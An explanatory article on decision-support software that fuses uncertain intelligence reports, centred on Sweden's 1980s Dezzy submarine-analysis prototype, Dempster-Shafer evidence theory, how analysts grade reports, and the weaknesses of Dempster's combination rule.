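# Decision-support systems that fuse uncertain intelligence reports into evidence maps and ranked paths, and what analysts must be able to check

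## What these systems do and where they came from

A decision-support system is software that organises information and suggests assessments or options to a person who decides. Some military systems of this kind help intelligence analysts who have many reports, none of them certain. Each report is one item of intelligence, such as a fisherman's sighting or a signal from a seabed sensor, with a time, a place and somebody's judgement of how far to trust it. From these reports, the analyst has to work out how many objects are moving about, where each may be and how it got there. The software uses the mathematics of evidence to weigh and combine the reports, then displays a map of where an object may be and a ranked list of the paths it may have taken.

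Dezzy is the system that outsiders can follow most closely. A small group at Sweden's National Defence Research Establishment (FOA) built this prototype in the late 1980s to analyse reports of foreign submarines. It is old and modest compared with present-day systems such as the US military's Maven, but its builders published the formulas as well as the screens, so a reader can trace a single sighting from the database to its effect on the ranking.

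### The submarine hunts

In 1980 the Swedish navy spent several weeks hunting what it later judged to be two foreign submarines in the country's inner waters, close to its largest naval base. *Applying Data Mining and Machine Learning Techniques to Submarine Intelligence Analysis* (Bergsten, Schubert and Svensson, 1997) dates more than a decade of political unease and military vigilance from that hunt. In October 1981 a Soviet submarine, U 137, ran aground in the archipelago off Karlskrona, leaving no doubt about its presence. A year later the navy mounted its largest anti-submarine operation since the Second World War. From 1 October to 1 November 1982, according to the Naval Submarine League's *Submarine Intrusions in Sweden's Waters*, dozens of ships and helicopters used depth charges and mines against up to six suspected submarines in the Stockholm archipelago, mainly around Hårsfjärden,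 but forced none to the surface.

In April 1983 a Swedish government commission described a "likely course of events" at Hårsfjärden, in which three mother submarines and three mini-submarines, which it took to be Soviet, operated in the southern and central archipelago. A later official inquiry consulted the people who had prepared the material. *1983 års Ubåtsskyddskommission* (2001), the inquiry's chapter on the commission, reports that the defence staff and naval analysts had worked out several possible courses of events, and that people involved in this work were surprised to see one published as the likely one. Another analysis group had discussed similar scenarios and written that it saw no way to establish, with any higher degree of probability, how the submarines had moved. The inquiry explained that commanders need provisional pictures, often poor ones, because they must act at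 once, and that the commission had mistaken such a picture for one firm enough to support a political accusation. A second government commission, in 1995, declined to name a country for any incident except the grounding of U 137.

The analysts had considered rival hypotheses, but the printed text left them out. Software that lists every hypothesis with a number guards against this omission, provided the reader looks past the first row.

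Meanwhile the reports kept coming, peaking at about 1,000 a year in 1986–88 according to Bergsten and colleagues. Roughly 80% came from people rather than instruments, and civilians made about 80% of those human observations. The Swedish government (1995) later published one case that is probably typical of the better ones, in which two people fishing for cod off the coast of Småland one August day watched a tower-like object moving for a little over a minute, 300 to 400 metres away. In another, several people aboard a minesweeper saw a periscope at 300 metres turn towards the ship, speed up and go under. The Swedish air force magazine FV-nytt (1992) reported that the military still received several hundred reports in 1991, again mostly sightings by civilians.

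### Dezzy as its user met it

Late in 1986 the naval intelligence analysts tried an ordinary command-and-control system on this material and found it too inflexible. The FOA group offered them Cantor, a database system it had designed for large collections of data, including observations scattered over space and time. The work was top secret then, and the group could not even reveal that the work existed. For each report, Cantor stored the time, position and a quality grade; the kind of thing reported (a submarine, a diver, waves); and details such as size, speed, heading, shape, colour and sound.

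Dezzy added analysis to the database. It came out of a three-year anti-submarine project at FOA, and its builders presented it in June 1989 at MILINF, a defence trade fair and seminar in Enköping. The manuals for several of its components were still in press that year. In MILINF's opening speech, Wiktorin (1989), a major general on the defence staff, complained that not knowing what information they needed was a bigger problem for the armed forces than a lack of technology.

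The user worked through a series of menus and a map of the coast. An analyst could select reports, change them, do the same with the sensors, and so try out one hypothesis after another. Dezzy offered answers to each of the analyst's questions:

- **How many objects?** It looked for reports that could hardly concern the same vessel, for example because no submarine could have covered the distance between them in the time.
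- **Where?** It drew an evidence map for a chosen moment, in which the colour of each small area depended on how plausible it was that a submarine lay there.
- **By what route?** It ranked the possible paths. A path is a hypothesis about which reports are true sightings of one object, in time order, and which are false.

The system also used negative evidence, which is evidence against a hypothesis, to locate and track vessels. Examples are a long distance between two sightings, water too shallow for the vessel, and a sensor on the route that detected nothing.

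In the builders' published demonstration, the first contact comes at 22:30 in the southern Stockholm archipelago, and evidence maps follow at 22:45, 23:00 and 23:15. The program links the reports by the shortest routes between them, attributes them to two submarines, and lists many candidate paths for each. The analyst can plot these paths on the map before choosing one. All the reports were simulated, so the demonstration shows how the display worked but not how often the program was right.

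The builders concluded in 1989 that the method was useful for submarine intelligence, at least in peacetime scenarios with many observations, but that for some problems it needed much more work before practical use. Real reports proved harder to work with, and the group came to regard its path results as unconvincing because the observations were usually far too sparse. Even the densest sequences were not enough to reconstruct a credible track after the event, and the group decided that only a statistical treatment of the material could yield anything useful.

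Bergsten and colleagues tested whether about 800 of the better-graded human observations from 1986 to 1991 fell at random in time, and rejected randomness for every season they considered. They found no difference in frequency between weekends and working days, which counts against the idea that the clusters only followed the number of people in the archipelago. These results do not establish that submarines caused the clusters. The researchers suggested that news of a suspected intrusion may make people readier to see and report things in the sea, but they describe no test of this. They also built a program that learned sequences of reports and predicted the next one. At best it had a 54% chance of being right, with an accuracy of 5 kilometres and 48 minutes, and that figure too came from simulation. They wrote that most of the key questions remained unanswered.

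### What the numbers mean

Dezzy's arithmetic comes from evidence theory, also called Dempster-Shafer theory or the theory of belief functions. The statistician Arthur Dempster began the theory, and Glenn Shafer developed it in a 1976 book. It lets part of one's belief stay uncommitted.

A calculation starts from a frame, the full list of mutually exclusive possibilities under consideration. For a single sighting, the smallest useful frame has two members, "submarine" and "no submarine". If the analyst trusts the report of a submarine to 0.6, "submarine" gets a mass of 0.6. Mass is the share of belief that a piece of evidence assigns to a set of possibilities as a whole, and not to any smaller set within it. The other 0.4 goes to the whole frame, "submarine or no submarine", and so favours neither possibility. Masses are never negative, they add up to 1, and the empty set gets none.

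Two sums follow. Support is the total mass that implies a hypothesis, and plausibility is the total mass that does not contradict it. With m for mass and A for the hypothesis:

- Support(A) = the sum of m(B) over every set B that lies inside A
- Plausibility(A) = the sum of m(B) over every set B that shares at least one possibility with A
- hence Plausibility(A) = 1 − Support(not A)

For "submarine" the support is 0.6 and the plausibility is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. The pair is the evidence interval, here [0.6, 1]. For "no submarine" the interval is [0, 0.4]: nothing speaks for it, and it could still be true. (Many authors say "belief" where Dezzy's builders often, and later sections always, say "support".)

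An evidence interval from 0.6 to 1 differs from a probability of 0.6, which would put 0.4 on "no submarine". The analyst's 0.6 is the probability that the witness is reliable. If the witness is reliable, a submarine was there. If not, the witness may have seen a log, but there may still have been a submarine in the bay. Let *q* be the chance of a submarine in that second case. The probability of a submarine is then 0.6 + 0.4*q*, which ranges from 0.6 when *q* is 0 to 1 when *q* is 1. The evidence interval covers this whole range because the analyst declines to put a number on *q*. Reporting a single probability of 0.6 amounts to setting *q* to 0, which means there is never a submarine when the witness is unreliable.

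In *Two Theories of Probability*, Shafer gives the example of an elderly neighbour who tells him that Shafer's house was once the office of a small quarry. The neighbour is unsure and his memory is doubtful, so Shafer commits only 0.2 of his belief to the claim. He has no evidence against it, so he commits none to its denial.

Someone who prefers ordinary probability will reply that analysts usually know something about *q*. If submarines are rare in a certain bay, a *q* of 0.05 may be fair, and the probability is then 0.62, near the bottom of the interval. An interval that runs up to 1 ignores this knowledge unless the analyst enters it as separate evidence. But intervals let the analyst distinguish thin evidence from divided evidence. One report trusted to 0.6 gives [0.6, 1], while a large body of evidence that puts 0.6 on "submarine" and 0.4 on "no submarine" gives [0.6, 0.6]. A single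 probability would be 0.6 in both cases, though in the first it may well be sensible to look for more reports next.

Mass can also go to a group of possibilities, which is useful when a witness is vague. Suppose a submarine must be in one of three bays, and a report trusted to 0.6 places it in either the north or the middle bay. A mass of 0.6 goes to that pair, and the remaining 0.4 goes to all three bays together.

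| Hypothesis | Support | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| North bay | 0 | 1 |
| North or middle bay | 0.6 | 1 |
| South bay | 0 | 0.4 |

The north bay has a support of 0 and a plausibility of 1. A bay with no reports has the same interval, [0, 1], so high plausibility alone does not indicate that anything is there. Dezzy merges the masses from several reports using Dempster's rule, the standard way to combine independent evidence.

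### Before and after Dezzy

The Swedish group adopted an approach that SRI International, a research institute in California, had been developing since the early 1980s. *Evidential Reasoning* (Lowrance and Garvey, 1983) started from the problem that sensors provide limited, partly processed information that does not reduce to simple truths. By the time of *Automating Argument Construction* (Lowrance, 1986), the US Navy, the US Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, were sponsoring the work, which had grown to include seven operations on evidence. For example, fusion combines bodies of evidence, and discounting lowers the weight of a less trustworthy source. SRI had also written Gister, a menu-driven program for building an argument as a graph, then altering and questioning it. *Automating Argument Construction for Intelligence Analysis* (Lowrance and Garvey, 1987) presented the same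 methods at a military computing conference. Dezzy's builders cited SRI's work and thanked Lowrance for his help.

Dezzy did not yet have a way to find out which inputs contribute most to a result, and they wanted this from SRI too. Strat and Lowrance (1989) admitted in *Explaining Evidential Analyses* that programs based on belief functions had until then offered only the most rudimentary explanations of their conclusions. Their remedy was sensitivity analysis, which examines how much a conclusion shifts when an input changes.

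Schubert's thesis, *Cluster-based Specification Techniques in Dempster-Shafer Theory for an Evidential Intelligence Analysis*, continued the Swedish work by developing methods for sorting reports by submarine and then calculating support and plausibility for each submarine's possible tracks. SRI found new uses for Gister. Sheehy's *Reasoning System Thinks One Step Ahead of Adversary* describes it as a means of predicting the next move of a vehicle or missile, and mentions a project with DARPA to apply it to crisis warning. Lowrance told Sheehy that the program's last step, gisting, produces a single statement without uncertainty for use in a command-and-control database. This is convenient for a commander, but it discards the width of the interval, which is evidence theory's main advantage over a single number.

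Other American groups tried to make the theory easier for analysts to use. At the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, *A Layered Dempster-Shafer Approach to Scenario Construction and Analysis* presented an interface for comparing rival scenarios. The paper argued that evidence theory needs less input from analysts than a Bayesian network does, because they do not have to specify the joint probabilities completely. In *Visualizing Dempster-Shafer Possibility Trees*, partly funded by a grant from the US Department of Homeland Security, Gauntt, Vergara and colleagues objected to commercial tools that colour a network of suspects and hide the reasoning behind the colour. Their prototype, from about 2010, drew a black bar and a grey bar beside each possible chain of events to show its belief and plausibility.

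## How a report is given a weight

Someone had to decide how far to trust each report before Dezzy could draw a map or rank a path. The calculation represents that judgement as a number *p* between 0 and 1. Evidence theory specifies how *p* is then used but gives no method for finding it. An analyst may choose *p* directly or derive it from a grade that someone else gave the report. To derive it, the analyst also has to know what that person meant by the grade.

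### From a judgement to a mass

The sighting trusted to 0.6 is an example of a simple support function, which assigns mass *p* to the report's claim and the remaining 1 − *p* to the whole frame. The evidence interval for the claim is then [*p*, 1].

Often there are two judgements to make, one about the sighting and one about the source. Suppose a ferry captain's description of a tower in the water would earn a mass of 0.8 on "submarine" if the captain were fully dependable. Discounting lowers that mass to allow for doubts about the captain. With *r* for the reliability of the source, from 0 to 1:

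- new m(A) = *r* × m(A), for every set A smaller than the frame
- new m(frame) = *r* × m(frame) + (1 − *r*)

| Reliability *r* | Mass on "submarine" | Mass on the frame | Evidence interval for "submarine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | [0.8, 1] |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.4 | [0.6, 1] |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 | [0.2, 1] |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | [0, 1] |

In the last row the captain's report has no effect. The upper end of the interval stays at 1 in every row, so discounting treats a poor source as uninformative rather than dishonest. If an agent regularly plants false reports, a report from that agent is evidence against the claim, and the analyst has to enter it as mass on the denial.

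It is easy to confuse *p* with the probability that the report is true. An analyst who thinks a report 60% likely to be true should usually enter less than 0.6. Let *t* be the probability that the claim is true, and *q*, as before, the chance that it is true even when the source is unreliable. Then *t* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*, which gives

*p* = (*t* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

If *t* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.2, *p* is 0.5. Entering 0.6 as *p* instead would imply a probability of 0.68, more than the analyst believes. If *t* is lower than *q*, the report has made its own claim less likely. The formula then gives a negative number, and no mass on the claim can represent the report's effect.

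### The letter and the digit

NATO forces grade a report with a letter for the source and a digit for the content. The scheme also goes by the name of the Admiralty Code, after the British naval intelligence staff who devised it in the Second World War. The letters run from A, completely reliable, to E, unreliable, and depend largely on the source's record. F means that there is no basis for judging the source. Icard (2024), in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*, sets out the official definitions of the digits:

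- **1, confirmed:** other independent sources confirm it.
- **2, probably true:** nobody has confirmed it, but it is consistent with other information.
- **3, possibly true:** nobody has confirmed it, but it agrees with some other information.
- **4, doubtfully true:** it is possible, and there is no other information on the subject.
- **5, improbable:** other information contradicts it.
- **6, cannot be judged:** there is no basis for an opinion.

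A report is rated B2 if its source is usually reliable (B) and its content is probably true (2). Under NATO doctrine, officers are to judge the letter and the digit independently.

The code suits an agent or a sensor with a track record better than a member of the public who reports once. The two cod fishers off Småland would get an F because nobody had a record of earlier reports from them. If there was no other information about that stretch of water, their report would probably get a 4, "doubtfully true", under the definitions, though a lack of other reports is hardly a reason to doubt them. If someone else reported a tower nearby the next day, the grade could rise to 3 or 2, even though what the first pair saw had not changed.

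The digit already reflects agreement with other reports. If an analyst derives *p* from it and the software then combines the report with those same reports, the agreement is counted twice, which violates the assumption in Dempster's rule that the evidence is independent. It is safer to base *p* on the source and the conditions of the sighting (distance, light, duration) and let the combination step account for agreement between reports.

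### How officers read the code

In the 1960s Baker, McKendry and Mace studied the grades that US Army intelligence staff gave reports in field exercises. Fewer than half of the reports were graded at all. Of the 695 grades that Icard takes from their study, 518 were B2, and 608 had a letter and digit of matching rank (A1, B2, C3 and so on). Staff never used 21 of the 36 possible combinations. Good sources do tend to supply good information, which may explain some of this pattern, but giving three grades in four as B2 looks more like habit. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who study intelligence analysis, have suggested that B2 is easy to defend because it lets staff recommend a report without sounding overconfident. A program that marked everything B2 would have matched these grades about 75% of the time, so agreement with past grades is a weak test of software that rates reports automatically.

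A follow-on study by Baker and Mace compared the grades that officers on an intelligence course gave to reports with the school's answers. The letters differed about 15% of the time and the digits 49%. Giving the officers a flow diagram of simple questions to guide the decision did not help. The school's answers were also judgements, but the higher rate of disagreement on digits suggests that the digit is much harder to apply consistently.

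Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, studied how people who receive the grades interpret them. The subjects were 37 US Army captains near the end of their intelligence training, who did most of the tasks twice, two weeks apart. In one task, they imagined a report that their camp would be attacked the next day, graded with only a letter or only a digit, and estimated the probability of the attack.

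| Source rating | Mean probability | Content rating | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, completely reliable | 0.86 | 1, confirmed by other sources | 0.93 |
| B, usually reliable | 0.73 | 2, probably true | 0.79 |
| C, fairly reliable | 0.57 | 3, possibly true | 0.61 |
| D, not usually reliable | 0.36 | 4, doubtfully true | 0.38 |
| E, unreliable | 0.18 | 5, improbable | 0.21 |

The mean answers fall steadily down the scale, but individual officers differed widely. Their answers ranged from 0.40 to 0.80 for both "fairly reliable" (C) and "possibly true", so one captain's C could carry twice the weight of another's. Samet had already excluded 12 of the 49 officers who attended both sessions because their answers were incoherent, so the disagreement may well be wider in practice.

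The captains agreed much better on the order of the ratings. When they gave probabilities to all 25 combinations from A1 to E5, the rank correlation between pairs of captains averaged 0.89, where 1 would mean the same order. That is good enough for deciding which report to read first. But Dempster's rule multiplies the numbers themselves, and two analysts with the same ranking can give it very different masses.

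The bottom of the scale is the hardest part to translate. The captains' 0.18 for an unreliable source could mean that they ignore the source and consider attacks rare, or that they treat its report as evidence against the claim. In evidence theory, the first reading puts all the mass on the frame, and the second puts some of it on "no attack". Samet's question gave no background rate for attacks, so it is impossible to tell from the answers which reading the captains had in mind.

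The captains also seem to have treated "cannot be judged" as a bad mark. In another task, they knew one half of a grade and estimated the chances for the missing half. Ten treated the letter and digit as unrelated, as the manual required. The other 27 thought an F source was more likely to go with a 5 (0.21, after rescaling) than with a 1 (0.09). Evidence theory was designed to separate ignorance from disbelief, but it cannot do so if the person supplying the number has already confused them.

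When asked directly, 24 of the 37 said they could not truly judge source and content independently. Icard accepts this and proposes a formal logic in which the digit sets an initial level of credibility and the letter then adjusts it. This order resembles discounting, in which the analyst weighs the sighting first and then corrects for the source.

In Samet's study, the content digit accounted for about 4.5 times as much of the variation in the captains' answers as the source letter did. Lowering the content rating by one digit changed their answers about as much as lowering the source rating by two letters. Their answers averaged 0.38 for an A5 report (completely reliable source, improbable content) and about 0.75 for an E1 report (unreliable source, confirmed content).

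Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) did not find the same imbalance in present-day analysts. They asked 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts to rate codes, with no report attached, on scales from 0 to 100. The analysts judged E1 somewhat more likely to be accurate than A5, but their ratings did not clearly differ between A3 and C1 or between C5 and E3. When asked how trustworthy the information was, they gave the code with the better source a higher rating in all three pairs. The wording may explain part of the contrast with 1975. Samet's digit 1 meant "confirmed by other sources", which makes the original source nearly irrelevant, whereas 1 on the newer scale means "completely credible". Either way, a table for converting codes to masses that fits one group of analysts and one form of question may not fit another group or question.

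Kelly and colleagues also repeated many of their questions to see whether analysts gave the same answer twice. An earlier study led by Mandel had found people less consistent when the letter and digit conflicted. Kelly and colleagues did not find this effect, and it disappeared from the earlier data when they rescored those data with a different measure of error. Analysts who were inconsistent on one kind of code did tend to be inconsistent on the others, with correlations from 0.28 to 0.51. The 175 members of the public tested for comparison rated the codes in much the same way as the analysts, so either training had taught the analysts little about reading the code or people interpret it mostly by ordinary intuition.

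### The Swedish categories

The Swedish defence authorities used their own scheme to sort more than 6,000 reports into four quality categories, with two further headings for "no submarine activity" and "not decidable". Bergsten and colleagues describe the top category, "confirmed activity" (category 1), as reserved for observations that were provably true in a legal sense. Of the more than 1,500 reports that gave a distance of less than 100 metres, about 400 reached categories 1 to 3 and only 40 reached category 1.

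The 1995 Submarine Commission accepted that people had made credible observations of foreign submarines, but said that nobody could state how many or draw a line between them and the rest. Bergsten and colleagues took this as a rejection of the classification's relevance. The sentence they quote does not mention the categories, but their inference is natural because a quality category draws such a line. Their own tests of whether sightings fell at random in time also depended on the classification, because they used only reports in categories 1 to 3.

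The categories also measure something different from *p*. Category 1 requires court-like proof of the observation. Two experienced sailors who watch a periscope for a minute at 80 metres, without a camera, may be very likely right but have no proof. Their report would miss category 1, though an analyst might sensibly give it a *p* of 0.8. Bergsten and colleagues give no rule for turning a category into a mass, and the definition of the top category does not supply one.

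For most of the Swedish reports, nobody ever found out whether a submarine had been there, so there was no record from which to calculate *p* as a frequency, the share of similar reports whose sources had proved reliable. Weather forecasters can do something like this because they find out the next day whether it rained.

The alternative is to treat *p* as a comparison. An analyst who enters 0.6 judges the evidence to be about as strong as the word of a witness known to be reliable six times in ten. Another analyst may think 0.3 is closer, and later events may never show which of them was right. This makes *p* a stated assumption rather than a measurement, but it still has some use because a colleague can object to the 0.6 and rerun the calculation with 0.3. Carr (2008), in *Investigating the applicability of Bayesian networks to the analysis of military intelligence*, reports a similar finding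 from a 1972 trial in which analysts forecast a possible Soviet attack on China's nuclear forces. Explicit probabilities did not make the forecasts significantly more accurate, but they left a clear record of how uncertain each item was and why.

### Judging items singly and together

If *p* expresses a personal judgement, it matters whether people give the same judgement when asked in a different way. Carr tested this on serving British Army officers. In the first experiment, 13 officers ranked major or above imagined advancing on an enemy outpost that had a 50% chance of having been reinforced. They answered simple questions one at a time, such as how likely a reconnaissance team was to report armour if armour was there. Carr entered each officer's answers into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, to calculate what they implied together. The officers also estimated these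 combined results directly, without knowing that their earlier answers already determined them.

When only armour had been reported, the officers' direct estimates of the chance of reinforcement were, on average, fairly close to the calculated ones. As reports of anti-tank weapons and then mortars came in, the officers increasingly overestimated that chance. Carr repeated the experiment with ten more officers, and the gap grew in the same way. Nine of these ten said that even a section of about eight men would have some anti-tank weapon, so a report of anti-tank weapons should barely have changed their estimates. Carr concluded that the officers had in effect treated each sighting as independent of the others. The samples were small, though, and Carr acknowledges that some officers may have understood the situation differently from the way the network represented it. In that case, part of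 the gap would reflect the model rather than a mistake by the officers.

The networks also show that a report's weight depends on the question. One officer's figures implied that a reconnaissance report of armour raised the probability of armour at the outpost to 0.91, but the probability of reinforcement only to 0.64. An analyst who enters the weight of a trustworthy sighting of a periscope-like object directly on "foreign submarine" skips the same kind of step, from what the witness saw to what it means.

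Officers did not always prefer the source that was more informative by their own estimates. When Carr asked seven more officers whether they would rather have a reconnaissance report or a sensor report to decide if armour was present, six chose reconnaissance. Yet their separate answers implied that the sensor report was more informative for six of the seven. Carr suggests that they may have had more experience with reconnaissance teams than with electronic sensors. A similar preference among submarine analysts could distort how they weigh a naval officer's sighting against a report from a seabed microphone before any calculation starts.

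Carr's largest experiment was set in the lead-up to the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. In it, 38 officers considered four possible signs of a coming attack: a build-up of air defences, the mobilisation of reserves, a concentration of forces and the departure of foreign citizens. They ranked the signs by importance, then gave likelihood ratios (how many times more probable a sign is if an attack is coming than if it is not), and then gave conditional probabilities for a network. Of the 31 officers whose answers were usable, only two had a network that implied the same order as their direct ranking, and chance would produce one or two such matches.

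The two rankings partly agreed. On a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, the median agreement was 0.33, and 13 officers scored above 0.6, compared with about five expected by chance. Even so, most officers would have given a system designer a different ranking of the signs' value from the one their probabilities implied. None of the officers was familiar with intelligence work, which limits how far the result applies to trained analysts.

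Carr found conditional probabilities the least troublesome method overall, and advised using likelihood ratios only with people who regularly work with ratios or uncertain information. Dezzy's arithmetic needs a simpler input, one mass per report, and the software combines the masses. The analyst then avoids the task that Carr's officers did worst at, but only if the software accounts for dependence between the reports when it combines them.

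## How reports are combined, and when the result can be trusted

Once each report has a mass, the software has to merge the reports. Dezzy used Dempster's rule, which multiplies the masses of different reports and adds up the products. Anyone can do this by hand for two or three reports, which are enough to show the rule's main weaknesses.

### Dempster's rule by hand

Suppose two people on opposite shores report a submarine in the same bay, and the analyst gives each report a trust level of 0.6. Each report then has a mass of 0.6 on "submarine" and 0.4 on the whole frame. The rule multiplies each mass from the first report by each mass from the second and assigns the product to the possibilities that the two corresponding sets share.

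| | Second report: "submarine", 0.6 | Second report: frame, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **First report: "submarine", 0.6** | "submarine", 0.36 | "submarine", 0.24 |
| **First report: frame, 0.4** | "submarine", 0.24 | frame, 0.16 |

The products on "submarine" add up to 0.84, so the evidence interval is [0.84, 1]. If 0.6 is the probability that each witness is reliable, 0.84 is the probability that at least one of the two is.

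Vague reports can together support a more specific conclusion than any of them supports alone. In the three-bay example, suppose one report, trusted to 0.6, places the submarine in the north or middle bay, and another, trusted to 0.5, places it in the middle or south bay. Only the middle bay fits both, so it gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Another 0.3 stays on "north or middle", 0.2 on "middle or south" and 0.2 on the frame. The middle bay now has the interval [0.3, 1], and the plausibility of the north bay has dropped from 1 to 0.5.

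When two sets have no possibility in common, their product falls on a contradiction. The total of these products is the conflict, *k*. No mass may stay on a contradiction, so the rule drops the conflict and scales up the remaining masses until they add up to 1 again. Bergsten and Schubert (1993), in *Dempster's Rule for Evidence Ordered in a Complete Directed Acyclic Graph*, state the rule in a form equivalent to this:

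- *k* = the sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over every pair B and C with nothing in common
- m(A) = the sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over every pair whose common part is exactly A, divided by 1 − *k*

If one report trusted to 0.6 supports "submarine" and another trusted to 0.6 supports "no submarine", *k* is 0.36. The other products are 0.24 for each side and 0.16 for the frame. Dividing these by 1 − *k*, or 0.64, gives 0.375 for each side and 0.25 for the frame, so the interval for "submarine" is [0.375, 0.625]. With more reports, the software combines the first two, then combines the result with the third, and so on, and the order doesn't affect the final result.

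### The argument for using it

The case for trusting the combined masses has three premises:

1. The sources are independent.
2. The frame is complete, so one of the listed possibilities is true.
3. Dropping the conflict and rescaling the rest does no harm.

Shafer defended the rule with a story in which all of these hold. Several agents each pick a code at random, with known chances and without consulting each other. Each agent then uses the code to encode a true message. The receiver does not know which codes they picked, so he decodes every message with every possible code. Some combinations of codes yield messages that contradict each other. Since all the messages are true, the agents cannot have used those combinations, so the receiver can rule them out and rescale the chances of the rest.

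The comparison with randomly coded messages fits two witnesses who contradict each other fairly well. At least one of them must be unreliable, so the analyst should trust each of them less, and rescaling lowers each one's chance of being reliable from 0.6 to 0.375. But Wilson (2013), in *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule*, points out that it is often very hard to say whether real evidence resembles such messages, or whether the codes would be independent. Wilson also criticises Dempster's original explanation for first treating the sources as independent and then removing the contradictory combinations, because anyone who knows that certain combinations are impossible already knows that the sources are linked.

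Wilson derives Dempster's rule differently, by showing that it is the only rule that meets four conditions. The first two are that the rule gives zero probability to contradictory combinations and to combinations with an impossible part. The other two are assumptions that Wilson calls arguably reasonable. This derivation makes the independence assumption explicit, but someone still has to judge whether it holds for the reports being combined.

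### Five witnesses or one rumour

In *Beslutstödssystemet Dezzy*, by Bergsten, Schubert and Svensson (1989), the builders' overview of the system, independence is a very important precondition. Their example of a violation is two signals in quick succession from the same sensor. The overview also has a formula for the support that several reports give to "at least one submarine here", which is Dempster's rule applied to reports that all agree:

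Support = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

Five independent reports that each give a claim support of 0.3 combine to 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83. If all five are retellings of one rumour, there is only one piece of evidence and the support should be 0.3. If they go back to two separate sightings, it should be 0.51. The formula gives 0.83 in every case, because the input is always five values of 0.3.

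The overview appears to print a sum in this formula where it should print a product. With a sum, two reports of 0.6 would give 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, less than either report alone, and five reports of 0.3 would give −2.5. This is probably a misprint, and it does not show that the program itself added instead of multiplying. An analyst with access to the software can check which it does in a minute by running two made-up reports through it.

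Sources can also be partly dependent. Suppose two witnesses make the same claim, each is reliable with probability 0.6, and both are reliable with probability *c*. The support for the claim is the probability that at least one is reliable, which is 0.6 + 0.6 − *c*. If the witnesses are independent, *c* is 0.36 and the support is 0.84. If they are always reliable or unreliable together, perhaps because they watched from the same place with the same binoculars, *c* is 0.6 and the support stays at 0.6, so the second report adds nothing.

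The sources' reliability must be independent, but their reports can be related. Two people may report a submarine because there is one, and the rule should reward that agreement. The computer scientist Judea Pearl argues in *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"* that evidence is only worth having if it depends on the truth, so good items of evidence will depend on each other through it. Reliability is not independent when a drifting log fools everyone on the beach, or when a news broadcast makes a whole coast jumpy. People are poor at noticing such links unaided, as Carr's officers showed when they treated related sightings as separate evidence.

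### Possibilities missing from the frame

Dezert (2017), in *Information Fusion with Belief Functions and Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Support*, says the standard theory assumes a closed world. The combination rule can only move belief among the listed possibilities.

Suppose the frame contains only the three bays. Searches of all three find nothing, and the analyst gives each search a mass of 0.8 against the bay it covered. The conflict is 0.8³ = 0.512. After rescaling, each bay has a support of 0.26, although it had none before the searches and the only new evidence about it was against it. This happens because the frame includes no location outside the three bays, so the rule assumes the submarine is in one of them.

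With "elsewhere" added to the frame, the same searches produce no conflict. "Elsewhere" gets a support of 0.512, and each bay has the interval [0, 0.2]. *A Belief-Function Based Decision Support System* (Xu, Hsia and Smets, 2013) includes this option in an example about a radioactive leak near a river. The frame lists seven known dumps and one unknown location. If a water test upstream of the known dumps is positive, the system advises against digging at any of them, which it could hardly do if the frame held only those seven.

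### When reports contradict each other

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published the best-known example against rescaling in 1979. His example involved two doctors who disagreed about a diagnosis, but the same arithmetic applies to bays. One source assigns 0.99 to the north bay and 0.01 to the middle bay. The other assigns 0.99 to the south bay and 0.01 to the middle bay. The sources agree only on the middle bay, where the product is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The remaining 0.9999 is conflict. Rescaling divides 0.0001 by 0.0001, which gives the middle bay a support of 1, even though both sources thought it very unlikely.

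Defenders of the rule can reply that this result follows from the inputs. The first source gave the south bay exactly zero and the second gave the north bay exactly zero, so together they ruled out everything except the middle bay. Multiplying ordinary probabilities gives the same result. On this view, the mistake is assigning zeros, which imply a certainty that no witness or sensor has, and the remedy is to discount the sources.

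If the analyst sets the reliability of each source at 0.99, support for the middle bay falls from 1 to 0.015, while the north and south bays get 0.49 each. At a reliability of 0.9, the figures are 0.010 and 0.47. The reply is therefore right that discounting the sources fixes the result. But the original support of 1 was a poor basis for sending a ship, because a 1% doubt about each source removes almost all of it.

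Another reply is to question the frame, which is the list of possible locations. The vessel may be in a fourth bay, or there may be two vessels, in which case the sources do not disagree. Adding "elsewhere" to the frame does not help on its own, because neither source gave it any mass and the middle bay would still get 1. The analyst also has to discount the sources, so that some mass is left uncommitted and could belong to "elsewhere".

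The user should see the conflict beside the result, whatever its cause. Dezzy reported conflict as a percentage, 100 × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *q*, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the masses of two reports and *q* is the strength of the evidence that no single vessel could have made the journey between them. Two reports with masses of 0.6 and evidence of strength 0.5 against the journey give a conflict of 18%.

The conflict percentage is easy to misread. If both of Zadeh's sources had put 0.99 on the north bay, and one had put the remaining 0.01 on the middle bay and the other on the south bay, the conflict would be only 0.02. The north bay would still get a support of exactly 1, more than either source gave it. Conflict also grows with the number of reports. Ten independent reports of 0.3 for "submarine" and ten of 0.3 against produce a conflict of 0.94, although no pair of them contributes more than 0.09.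 A high figure may mean that something is wrong with the frame, or only that there are many weak reports.

### Other ways to combine

Philippe Smets's transferable belief model omits the rescaling and leaves the conflict as mass on the empty set. In Zadeh's example, the middle bay keeps its 0.0001 and the empty set holds 0.9999, a sign that the truth may lie outside the frame. Wilson objects that the ordinary theory can represent this with an extra possibility such as "elsewhere". He adds that if the analyst knows the frame is complete, it is perverse to pretend otherwise for part of the calculation. But analysts will often be unsure whether the frame is complete, and seeing the conflict at least prompts them to check.

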